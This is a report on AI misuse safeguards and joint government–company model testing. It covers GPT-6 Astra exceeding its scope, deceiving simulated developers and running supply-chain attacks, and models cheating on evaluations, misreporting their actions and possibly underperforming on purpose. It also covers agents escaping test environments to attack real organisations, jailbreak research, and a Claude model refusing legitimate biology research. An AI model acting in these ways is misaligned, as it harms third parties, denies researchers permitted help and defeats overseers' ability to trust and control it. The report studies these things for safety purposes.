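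- Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from a model, but said it could not verify the findings, as WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports. It also objected that GAO had not measured uplift, because nobody attempted the same plans without AI.
- OpenAI said GAO had not always separated ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. It put the requests behind 325 responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers.
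- Google said GAO had tested earlier models and that it continues to improve them.
- SpaceXAI, which owns Grok, said it moderates accounts differently according to risk, and that paid American accounts like GAO's are less risky than free or foreign ones.

Anthropic's objection about uplift is right. GAO agreed that a comparison would have been useful, though outside the scope of its work, and that it had run too few trials to rank the chatbots. But the objection does not explain why the chatbots gave help they were supposed to refuse. OpenAI also has a point, because MeriTalk notes that the investigators used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. SpaceXAI's reply is less reassuring, since an attacker in the United States can pay for an account.

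All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified its new results. Newer models are not always harder to misuse, and in an earlier review GAO mentioned researchers who claimed to have got past a new system's safeguards one day after its release. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the covert test, has called for legislation.

### Research requests refused by mistake

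Stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests, which can far outnumber the harmful ones blocked because so few requests come from attackers. Suppose one biology question in 10,000 comes from someone planning harm. A classifier that blocks 99% of the harmful questions and 1% of the rest would block about 100 harmless questions for every harmful one.

Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, who work on microbial genomics, documented one such refusal in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). They asked several models to research a method used on clinical samples, including how it affects mammalian cells. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Claude Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, gave Opus 5 a mark of 75%. The best answers from two of the open-weight models got 85%, and one of those answers cost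 five cents.

The two researchers acknowledge that this was one question, so it does not show how often Claude refuses legitimate work. They also report that, in a single week, an earlier Opus model refused basic questions about DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Such an inconsistent safeguard inconveniences scientists without reliably preventing misuse.

Wrongful refusals may also weaken safeguards indirectly. Constantinides and Quick found that most of the models that answered their requests were open-weight, and they advise researchers in affected fields to have another model ready. A company whose model refuses too many legitimate requests may therefore become unable to monitor some of the work it most wants to monitor.

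### Restricted release

Companies can reduce this problem by offering a restricted version to the public and a less restricted one to vetted users. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but reserved its most advanced cyber features for approved users.

The main argument for restricted release is that defenders can use a powerful model to find and repair flaws before attackers have one as good. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. But that time does little to help system owners who install patches slowly.

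The objections are mostly about who gets access. In February Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its biological and chemical classifiers. Only a few hundred other people had exemptions, not counting US government users with security clearances. Favouring large organisations is practical because an AI developer can check one employer's security and then rely on that check for thousands of staff. But a university laboratory may need the model just as much. Small organisations face the same problem in cybersecurity. Roth expects AI agents to make them more attractive targets, but they are unlikely to be among the first to get a restricted model.

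Approving more people would be fairer but riskier. If each of 10,000 approved users had a one in 10,000 chance each year of having their login stolen, criminals would steal about one login a year. Anthropic searches for leaked credentials, and since November 2025 it has given exemptions at large organisations only to the employees who need them, rather than to the whole organisation. It expects to grant more exemptions over time.

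Politics can also affect access. Sabin reports in the Axios newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity* that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon complicated the introduction of the company's newest models within the US government. Giving the government more control over releases would not necessarily make decisions about access clearer. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained that the Trump administration's oversight of new models was unpredictable and that its standards for judging national security risk were opaque (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

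### Open-weight models and the length of the head start

Classifiers, monitoring and identity checks work only on computers the developer controls, so they do not apply to downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Those copies keep the refusals trained into the model, but users can often remove them easily, and the developer cannot restore them.

Defenders have only a short head start. UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The leading open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. UK AISI considers the second comparison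 weaker evidence because it used only a few networks.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models for national security risks, has evaluated several Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, but its overall abilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the leading models overall.

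| Open-weight model | Tester | Tasks | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects tested | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | All subjects tested | 8 months |

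A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks about a third to a half as long as the leading models can. Open-weight models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, but extra attempts don't help if the task is beyond the model.

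If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight model would match its cyber abilities between January and April 2027, which is consistent with Haigh's forecast. This is only a rough guide, because UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat closed models' recent jumps in ability. The estimate also does not cover biology.

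Kimi K3, the next major Chinese release, narrowed the gap with some closed models but not with the best. UK AISI and CAISI tested the Moonshot AI model before its weights were public, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's launch. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a test of attacks on flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what code the target ran. The best comparison models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the public versions of those models would have been less useful to an attacker.

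Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused when it worked as an agent on ten exploit-development tasks. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI measured how detailed those answers were, not whether they were correct. These results show what users can get from the models without altering them.

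There are strong reasons to release open-weight models despite these risks. A hospital or security team can run one on its own computers without sending confidential data to an AI company, and can adapt it to its work. The developer cannot suddenly change or withdraw it. Researchers can examine how it works, as UK AISI does in some of its safety research. Defenders who cannot get into a restricted programme can use it. Tests by the companies Semgrep and Graphistry suggest that GLM-5.2 is competitive at some kinds of vulnerability detection and security investigation, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026).

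The Semafor opinion article *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that a ban would be futile and that people should prepare for powerful models without safeguards. Any one country would struggle to enforce a ban on files that people elsewhere can copy. But developers still choose whether to release each new model's weights, and they can test the model first or leave some dangerous material out of its training data. Anthropic removed some of this material from its own models' training data, though it thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the effect with further training.

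## How governments, companies and experts test models together

Developers do most of the pre-release testing of what their models can do. Since 2023, leading developers have also let British and American government bodies test some of their models, often alongside outside specialists. These arrangements are voluntary in both countries.

### Why nobody can do it alone

The developer can switch off a model's safeguards, give testers more computing power than a customer would get, and check whether a test question was in the training data. But it can't see most of the secret research on weapons. If a model proposed an unpublished solution to a problem in making a chemical weapon, the company's chemists might not be able to tell whether the idea was nonsense or something a state had already made work.

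A government with files on old weapons programmes may be able to tell whether a model's answers would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Its intelligence agencies also know more than an AI company does about who is trying to get such weapons and what is stopping them. They can't share much of this with the company, because even the right answer to a test question may be secret. Officials with security clearances therefore have to run the part of the test that uses secret information, and they need the company's permission to use an unreleased model.

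Outside specialists, such as virologists and professional hackers, know from practice which mistakes beginners make and which obstacles only look serious on paper. They also have less to lose than the developer if the model proves dangerous. But the developer often chooses them, pays them and controls what they can see. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. This overlooks the government institutes, though they too depend on companies for access.

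New York's new testing programme shows how little experts can do without access. The state launched it in November 2026 with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the scientists can study only what companies make public, which rules out unreleased models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said of dangers such as new biological threats that "no company can sufficiently mitigate these on their own", according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, his colleague Mia Glaese called for independent teams that test different assumptions. She was talking about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, but her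 point applies to misuse too. If two teams work independently and each finds 60% of a model's weaknesses, together they should find 84%, because the second team finds 60% of what the first one missed. If the second team only repeats the first team's tests, the total stays at 60%.

### How the arrangement developed

In July 2023, leading American AI companies made voluntary promises to the Biden White House, including one to have independent experts do some of the testing of new models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that companies agreed under Biden to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department and to follow the administration's testing guidelines.

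At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, a group of governments and companies agreed that governments should take part in testing before and after a model's release. This went further than the July promises, which let the companies choose their testers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations to the same month as the summit.

The American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Late that year the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude model and then OpenAI's o1 before release. The British institute, UK AISI, announced the o1 evaluation on 18 December.

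Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on national security and crime, and announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The American one became CAISI in June. The Commerce Department's announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

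Renaming the two institutes affected their work on misuse less than their work on other subjects. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons are national security problems by any definition, and both institutes kept testing for them.

Both governments also have an economic interest in the success of the companies they test. The British press release about the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists both testing for dangerous abilities and protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An institute that also promotes an industry has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, though there is no evidence that this has altered a result.

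On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its two agreements from 2024 to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Together, the agreements gave it access to models from five major developers, but not Meta, which had joined in the promises of July 2023. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had not yet released.

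### A test from start to finish

In 2025 OpenAI and CAISI jointly tested the security of an agent that could use websites on a person's behalf. The testers looked for ways an outsider could hijack the agent, whereas misuse testers look for harm its own user could do with it. The two kinds of test follow much the same steps, though, and companies have described few other joint tests so openly.

The developer first agrees to let the government test its systems. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can require access to an unreleased model. OpenAI agreed to testing in August 2024.

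According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards so that it can measure the models' abilities separately from their safeguards. A full assessment of misuse also needs to test the version that customers will use. Results are hard to interpret unless the testers say which version they tested.

Testers have to keep an agent with hacking skills away from real targets. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that UK AISI said in August 2026 that it had changed its protocols after models in its cyber tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Secret questions also need protection, and CAISI's agreements allow for tests in classified environments. CAISI's task is to lead the unclassified evaluations, which suggests that other agencies lead the classified ones.

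This step is awkward because the company doesn't want to hand over its weights and the government doesn't want to reveal its questions. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse private data without anyone handing it over. Such methods might eventually let officials test a private model without the company seeing the questions or the government seeing the weights.

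Specialists then write new tasks or choose existing ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends that CAISI start with the outcomes it most wants to prevent, work out which abilities could lead to them, and then write tests for those abilities. The centre notes that companies already run many complex and costly biological evaluations, and it worries about effort going into less serious risks.

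Hersman and Nelson's call to cover more likely attacks as well could lead to different tests. An attack with a 2% chance of killing 1,000 people and one with a 0.02% chance of killing 100,000 both amount to 20 expected deaths. Starting from the worst outcomes will favour tests for the second, although the expected harm is the same.

The testers run each task several times and examine how the model reached its answers. The score alone can mislead them, because models sometimes cheat, for example by finding the answer instead of solving the problem. UK AISI, in a July 2026 post, and CAISI have both written about this.

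The testers report what they found to the developer. OpenAI learned of two previously unknown flaws in its AI agent through its work with CAISI. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. Researchers then found that a sophisticated attacker could combine the flaws with a known way of hijacking AI systems to take over the agent's session and impersonate its user on other websites.

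Here the people who knew the product best had underestimated the danger. Finding the danger took expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI, which is a good reason to use mixed teams. However, this is only one case, and it may not be typical because OpenAI chose to publish it.

OpenAI then fixed the flaws. Developers can usually repair software flaws like these without making the product less useful. Dual-use knowledge is harder to deal with, because stronger classifiers, restricted access and delayed release all have drawbacks.

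UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for this work: to help governments understand the risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. The second purpose needs close, long-term cooperation so that testers can try to break each fix as well as the original system.

The developer decides when to release the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes that governments have mostly not set up review systems for AI like those they have for medicines and cars. CAISI and UK AISI can only report their findings to the company and their own governments. They cannot block a model's release the way a medicines regulator can keep an unsafe drug off the market.

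CAISI's agreements also cover testing of models that are already public. After a release, users discover new jailbreaks, and developers add tools that let an old model do new things. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to help evaluate AI systems that agencies may buy.

Testers don't need special access to assess a model that anyone can use. Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July 2026, eleven days after the model's launch, so the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI gave defenders a few days' warning before the planned release of the weights.

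### How testers share what they learn

CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several US government agencies. People from across government may help evaluate a model and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. CAISI works with agencies including the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

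Through the taskforce, testers can take a result to someone who understands what it means. A cyber tester may not know whether a model's success against industrial equipment matters to a real power station, but someone at the Energy Department may. NIST describes the taskforce only briefly, so outsiders can't tell how often testers get this kind of help.

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also set up institutes, according to The Star. Several institutes, including the British and American ones, belong to a network that began in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its joint exercises, members run the same tests on the same models, sometimes in several languages, and compare their methods and results. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on good practice, and it has published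 a list of key practices and open questions.

Institutes need common methods because small choices in how a test is run can change the result greatly. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 20%. One that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 89%. Both figures are correct, but a minister comparing them might think the model had greatly improved. UK AISI has released its evaluation software for anyone to use, which makes it easier for others to repeat a test exactly.

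Companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities they discover. Sharing is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and a user one company bans can open an account elsewhere.

The Forum's information sharing was on the agenda of a NIST workshop in May 2026. The workshop slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Companies, researchers and governments share information continuously to learn from each other and prevent harm. An incident report formally notifies a government body that something has happened. Companies that share information with each other therefore haven't necessarily told a government.

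Specialist groups such as SecureBio often supply the tests. Academics, developers and forecasters have all used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, so a small non-profit can influence how the field measures danger. But SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release only because OpenAI gave it access.

Developers also recruit individual experts. OpenAI has a $50,000 bounty programme in which vetted applicants try to break its biological safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. Bounties attract people who do not work for any institute, but they reward getting past the safeguards more than measuring how dangerous the model's answers are.

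### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use the companies' models for defence. An official description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, lists what each participant will contribute.

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models |
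| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, with access to models and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations, and possibly access to its Gemini and specialised science models |
| Basecamp Research, a British life sciences company | Access to its AI models for biology, and expertise |

Its first tasks will be to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Hindustan Times reports that the lab also aims to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The official description mentions preventing biological threats, including those that AI makes possible, but the lab's first tasks do not include testing models, which UK AISI already does.

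The lab will be an independent non-profit with enough autonomy to "move with the speed and focus of a frontier AI–bio company". Its scientific advisory committee will include members from universities, industry and non-profits. The lab will also work with the medicines regulator and the agencies responsible for human health, animal and plant health, and defence research. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that further details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge.

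Up to two-thirds of the headline total of £300 million comes from the companies, mostly as credits for using their own models. The lab can't use credits to pay a virologist or buy a freezer, and the credits may cost the companies much less than their face value. If running a model costs a company a fifth of what it charges customers, £100 million in credits costs it £20 million. The credits could still be very useful, since agents that work for hours on a scientific problem are expensive to run.

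The arrangement also gives the companies some influence. A lab that depends on Claude and GPT models may hesitate to criticise the firms behind them, and the published details do not cover what happens if a company withdraws. People also move between government and the companies. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). Because the lab is separate from UK AISI, the people who judge the models at least do not rely on the lab's credits.

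The same package included £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures, £130 million for cyber defence and an extra £120 million for UK AISI.

### Changes at the American centre

The American centre's leadership has been much less stable over the past year. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, announced the agreements of 5 May and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent body, is now also the centre's acting director.

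The centre has also been renamed again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change came after President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. For now, the order defines super intelligence as the same technologies that American law already calls AI, so the new name does not change what the centre tests.

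A change in who supervises the staff may matter more. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

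A White House official told The Information that the centre needed to be closer to the people who make decisions about AI, because coordination with the Commerce Department had been a problem. Others hope that the move will bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials might alter or play down its findings to please the technology industry. ABC News reports that the centre has stopped publishing its results, which makes it harder for outsiders to check for such interference. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

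That seems to be true of the centre's tests of models, though not of all its work. By mid-November, the latest model evaluation in NIST's news list was the joint assessment of Kimi K3 from July. The list also included new CAISSI guidance on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating AI systems. The centre may still be testing models privately, but the public now depends on UK AISI and the companies for most of what it knows about the strongest models released since July, including both Astra models.

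CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The extra £120 million for UK AISI is worth about $161 million at the exchange rate in press reports, or about 16 times CAISSI's annual funding.

The centre could change again soon. In October Trump gave a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, 120 days to recommend policies on subjects including cybersecurity and biosecurity. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill passes, a future administration would find it harder to close the centre without asking Congress.

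## What joint testing has found and where it falls short

The evidence that joint testing reduces risk is indirect. Testers report a weakness, the developer fixes it, and the testers find the new version harder to misuse. Such a fix reduces risk only if an attacker might otherwise have found the weakness, and almost nothing published examines how likely that is. The best evidence would come from comparing the harm people did with similar models released with and without joint testing, but nobody has run that experiment.

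### Weaknesses that developers fixed

The most detailed cases date from 2025. From May to August, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change its products, some to change how it enforced its rules, and some to train its classifiers further. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI tested each round of improvements.

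By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they found one. But OpenAI had given the testers inside information and switched off account bans for them. Some of the weaknesses they found would have been much harder for a criminal to discover, so the number of fixes probably overstates the gain in safety.

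OpenAI fixed the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent more quickly, within one business day. The attack CAISI built from them worked about half the time. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but OpenAI says CAISI's testers thought so, which means the case isn't evidence of insiders playing down a danger. It does show why testers need time, because CAISI would have reported two harmless bugs if it had stopped at its first conclusion.

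Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. This may be the strongest published example of joint testing improving safeguards, because a company is unlikely to redesign a system for publicity. NIST has confirmed that both companies made improvements, but it refers readers to the companies' own blog posts for details.

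There is also some evidence that safeguards are improving more widely. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But every system AISI tested still had some weakness. Developers were also improving their safeguards on their own, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from joint testing. The gain may not last, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

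### Findings and release decisions

There appears to be no published case of a government tester's finding clearly delaying or stopping a release. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber features after rating the model Critical, but it attributes that rating to its own investigation. Governments may have influenced other decisions in private. Neither institute can block a release, so their findings matter only if the developer acts on them. One advantage of this may be that companies show more to testers who can't stop them from selling a product.

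Before Astra's release, AISI gave the model a simulated security test with a limited scope and with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra went beyond that scope and completed a *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

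Astra used fake identities to deceive the simulated developers. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

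OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both results could be right, because an attack would seldom help with ordinary coding. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting independent findings of simulated attacks that were in Astra's system card. OpenAI therefore knew of such findings when it released Astra, and relied on its safeguards to prevent real attacks.

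AISI measured what Astra does without being asked, which OpenAI treats as a separate danger from misuse. But a model that can complete such an attack unprompted can presumably also complete one for a criminal. A run counted only if Astra attacked without being told to and succeeded, so its success rate when told to attack could be higher than 29.2%. For the same reason, GPT-5.5's score of zero does not show that it lacks the ability. The result also suggests that someone who wanted a small break-in could set off a much wider attack than they intended. AISI did not test whether Astra would help a person more than older models do, and users of the public version would face the classifiers that AISI had switched off.

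### Time and effort

Outside testers often have only a few days. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for AI developers, reports a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest cyber range took 42.6 hours. A tester with 48 hours could run many copies at once, but would have almost no time to study the results and try something else.

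More testing time would not always be enough. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026 and estimated that it could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, partly because only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Other problems appear only in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most worrying behaviour emerged later, during monitored use by Anthropic's staff. The institute concludes that developers should rely mainly on gradual release and continued monitoring, but that testing before release is still necessary.

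OpenAI and Anthropic both say that long collaborations reveal more than single tests, and their work with the two institutes in 2025 supports this. But the companies decide how long these collaborations last.

Testers may also get less out of a model than a determined attacker would. AISI has found that its limits on computing power affect even how fast the leading models appear to improve. Help Net Security reports that AISI also thinks human guidance could improve on its Zero Energy results. But few attackers have the developer's notes on how the safeguards work.

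### Models that recognise a test

The main limitation of the Astra results, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limitation in its own tests of Astra's behaviour. Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In an experiment AISI reported in April 2026, an agent in a sealed test environment identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite AISI's measures to prevent this.

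Whether a model detects that it is being tested matters less for tests of ability than for tests of behaviour. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it detected the simulation. But a model could also fail on purpose, which would make a dangerous model look harmless. AISI has evaluated ten methods of identifying deliberate failure.

Cheating by models can distort results in the other direction, and AISI found it in all of its cyber evaluations. Asking the models about it was an unreliable check, because they described their actions as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder.

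### Secrecy, law and gaps in coverage

CAISI has published few of its more than 40 evaluations. NIST credits its agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" without listing any. The fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic may be typical of what CAISI achieves or may be its best results. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a weakness could help attackers before the developer has fixed it. But that doesn't justify withholding how many serious weaknesses were found and how many were fixed.

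Private reviewers also depend on the developer's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. In this second review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research. Neither review covered weapons or cyberattacks by users, but the second shows that a reviewer with good access can disagree with a developer in public.

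Law and classification further limit tests of whether models can help with weapons, since testers can't make a nerve agent to check a model's advice and officials can't share much of what they know. Nuclear security offers a partial solution. Anthropic worked on safeguards there with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the Energy Department's laboratories, and it believes other areas of national security could copy this arrangement. There seems to be no similarly open account of such work on chemical or biological weapons.

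Many models also fall outside the agreements. CAISI's agreements cover five major American developers, while the FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, found that outside evaluators' access to leading models varies enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

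Testers can still examine open-weight Chinese models, but developers can't repair downloaded copies, so any lasting protection has to be part of the model. In October 2026 AISI reported that one such protection, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, worked for open-weight protein models without blocking too much else. But users might be able to undo it with further training.

### Tests that reached real organisations

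Evaluators learn most from cyber tests when a model has no safeguards and can work as a real attacker would. In 2026, those conditions led to attacks on real people and organisations.

| Who ran or built the test | Whose models | How they reached the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's | Agents broke out of the test environment | They breached the AI platform Hugging Face |
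| Irregular | Anthropic's | A setup error | Four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems |
| Irregular | OpenAI's | A setup error | A model broke into a real website |
| Irregular | Meta's | A setup error | A model compromised an outside organisation |
| AISI | Anthropic's and OpenAI's | AISI had allowed access | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions, with no known harm |

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) drew attention to Irregular's part in the cases at three companies. In the evaluation Irregular describes, its staff invented a target company without noticing that the name matched a real website. A few models attacked the real site instead of the simulated one. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot. But evaluators run many simulations,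 and at a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 runs is 39%.

At first, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after searching about 141,000 records of test runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, in records the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The companies disagree about what the incidents reveal. Irregular does not think they show anything notable about any particular model. Anthropic initially described them as closer to operational failures, because its models repeatedly described their environment as a simulation, but has since changed its view. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company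 and attacked anyway, on the assumption that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic now blames the models' reckless pursuit of the task and biased reasoning about the evidence, as well as the faulty setup. Its explanation is more convincing than Irregular's because Anthropic tested the alternative and had little to gain from criticising its own models.

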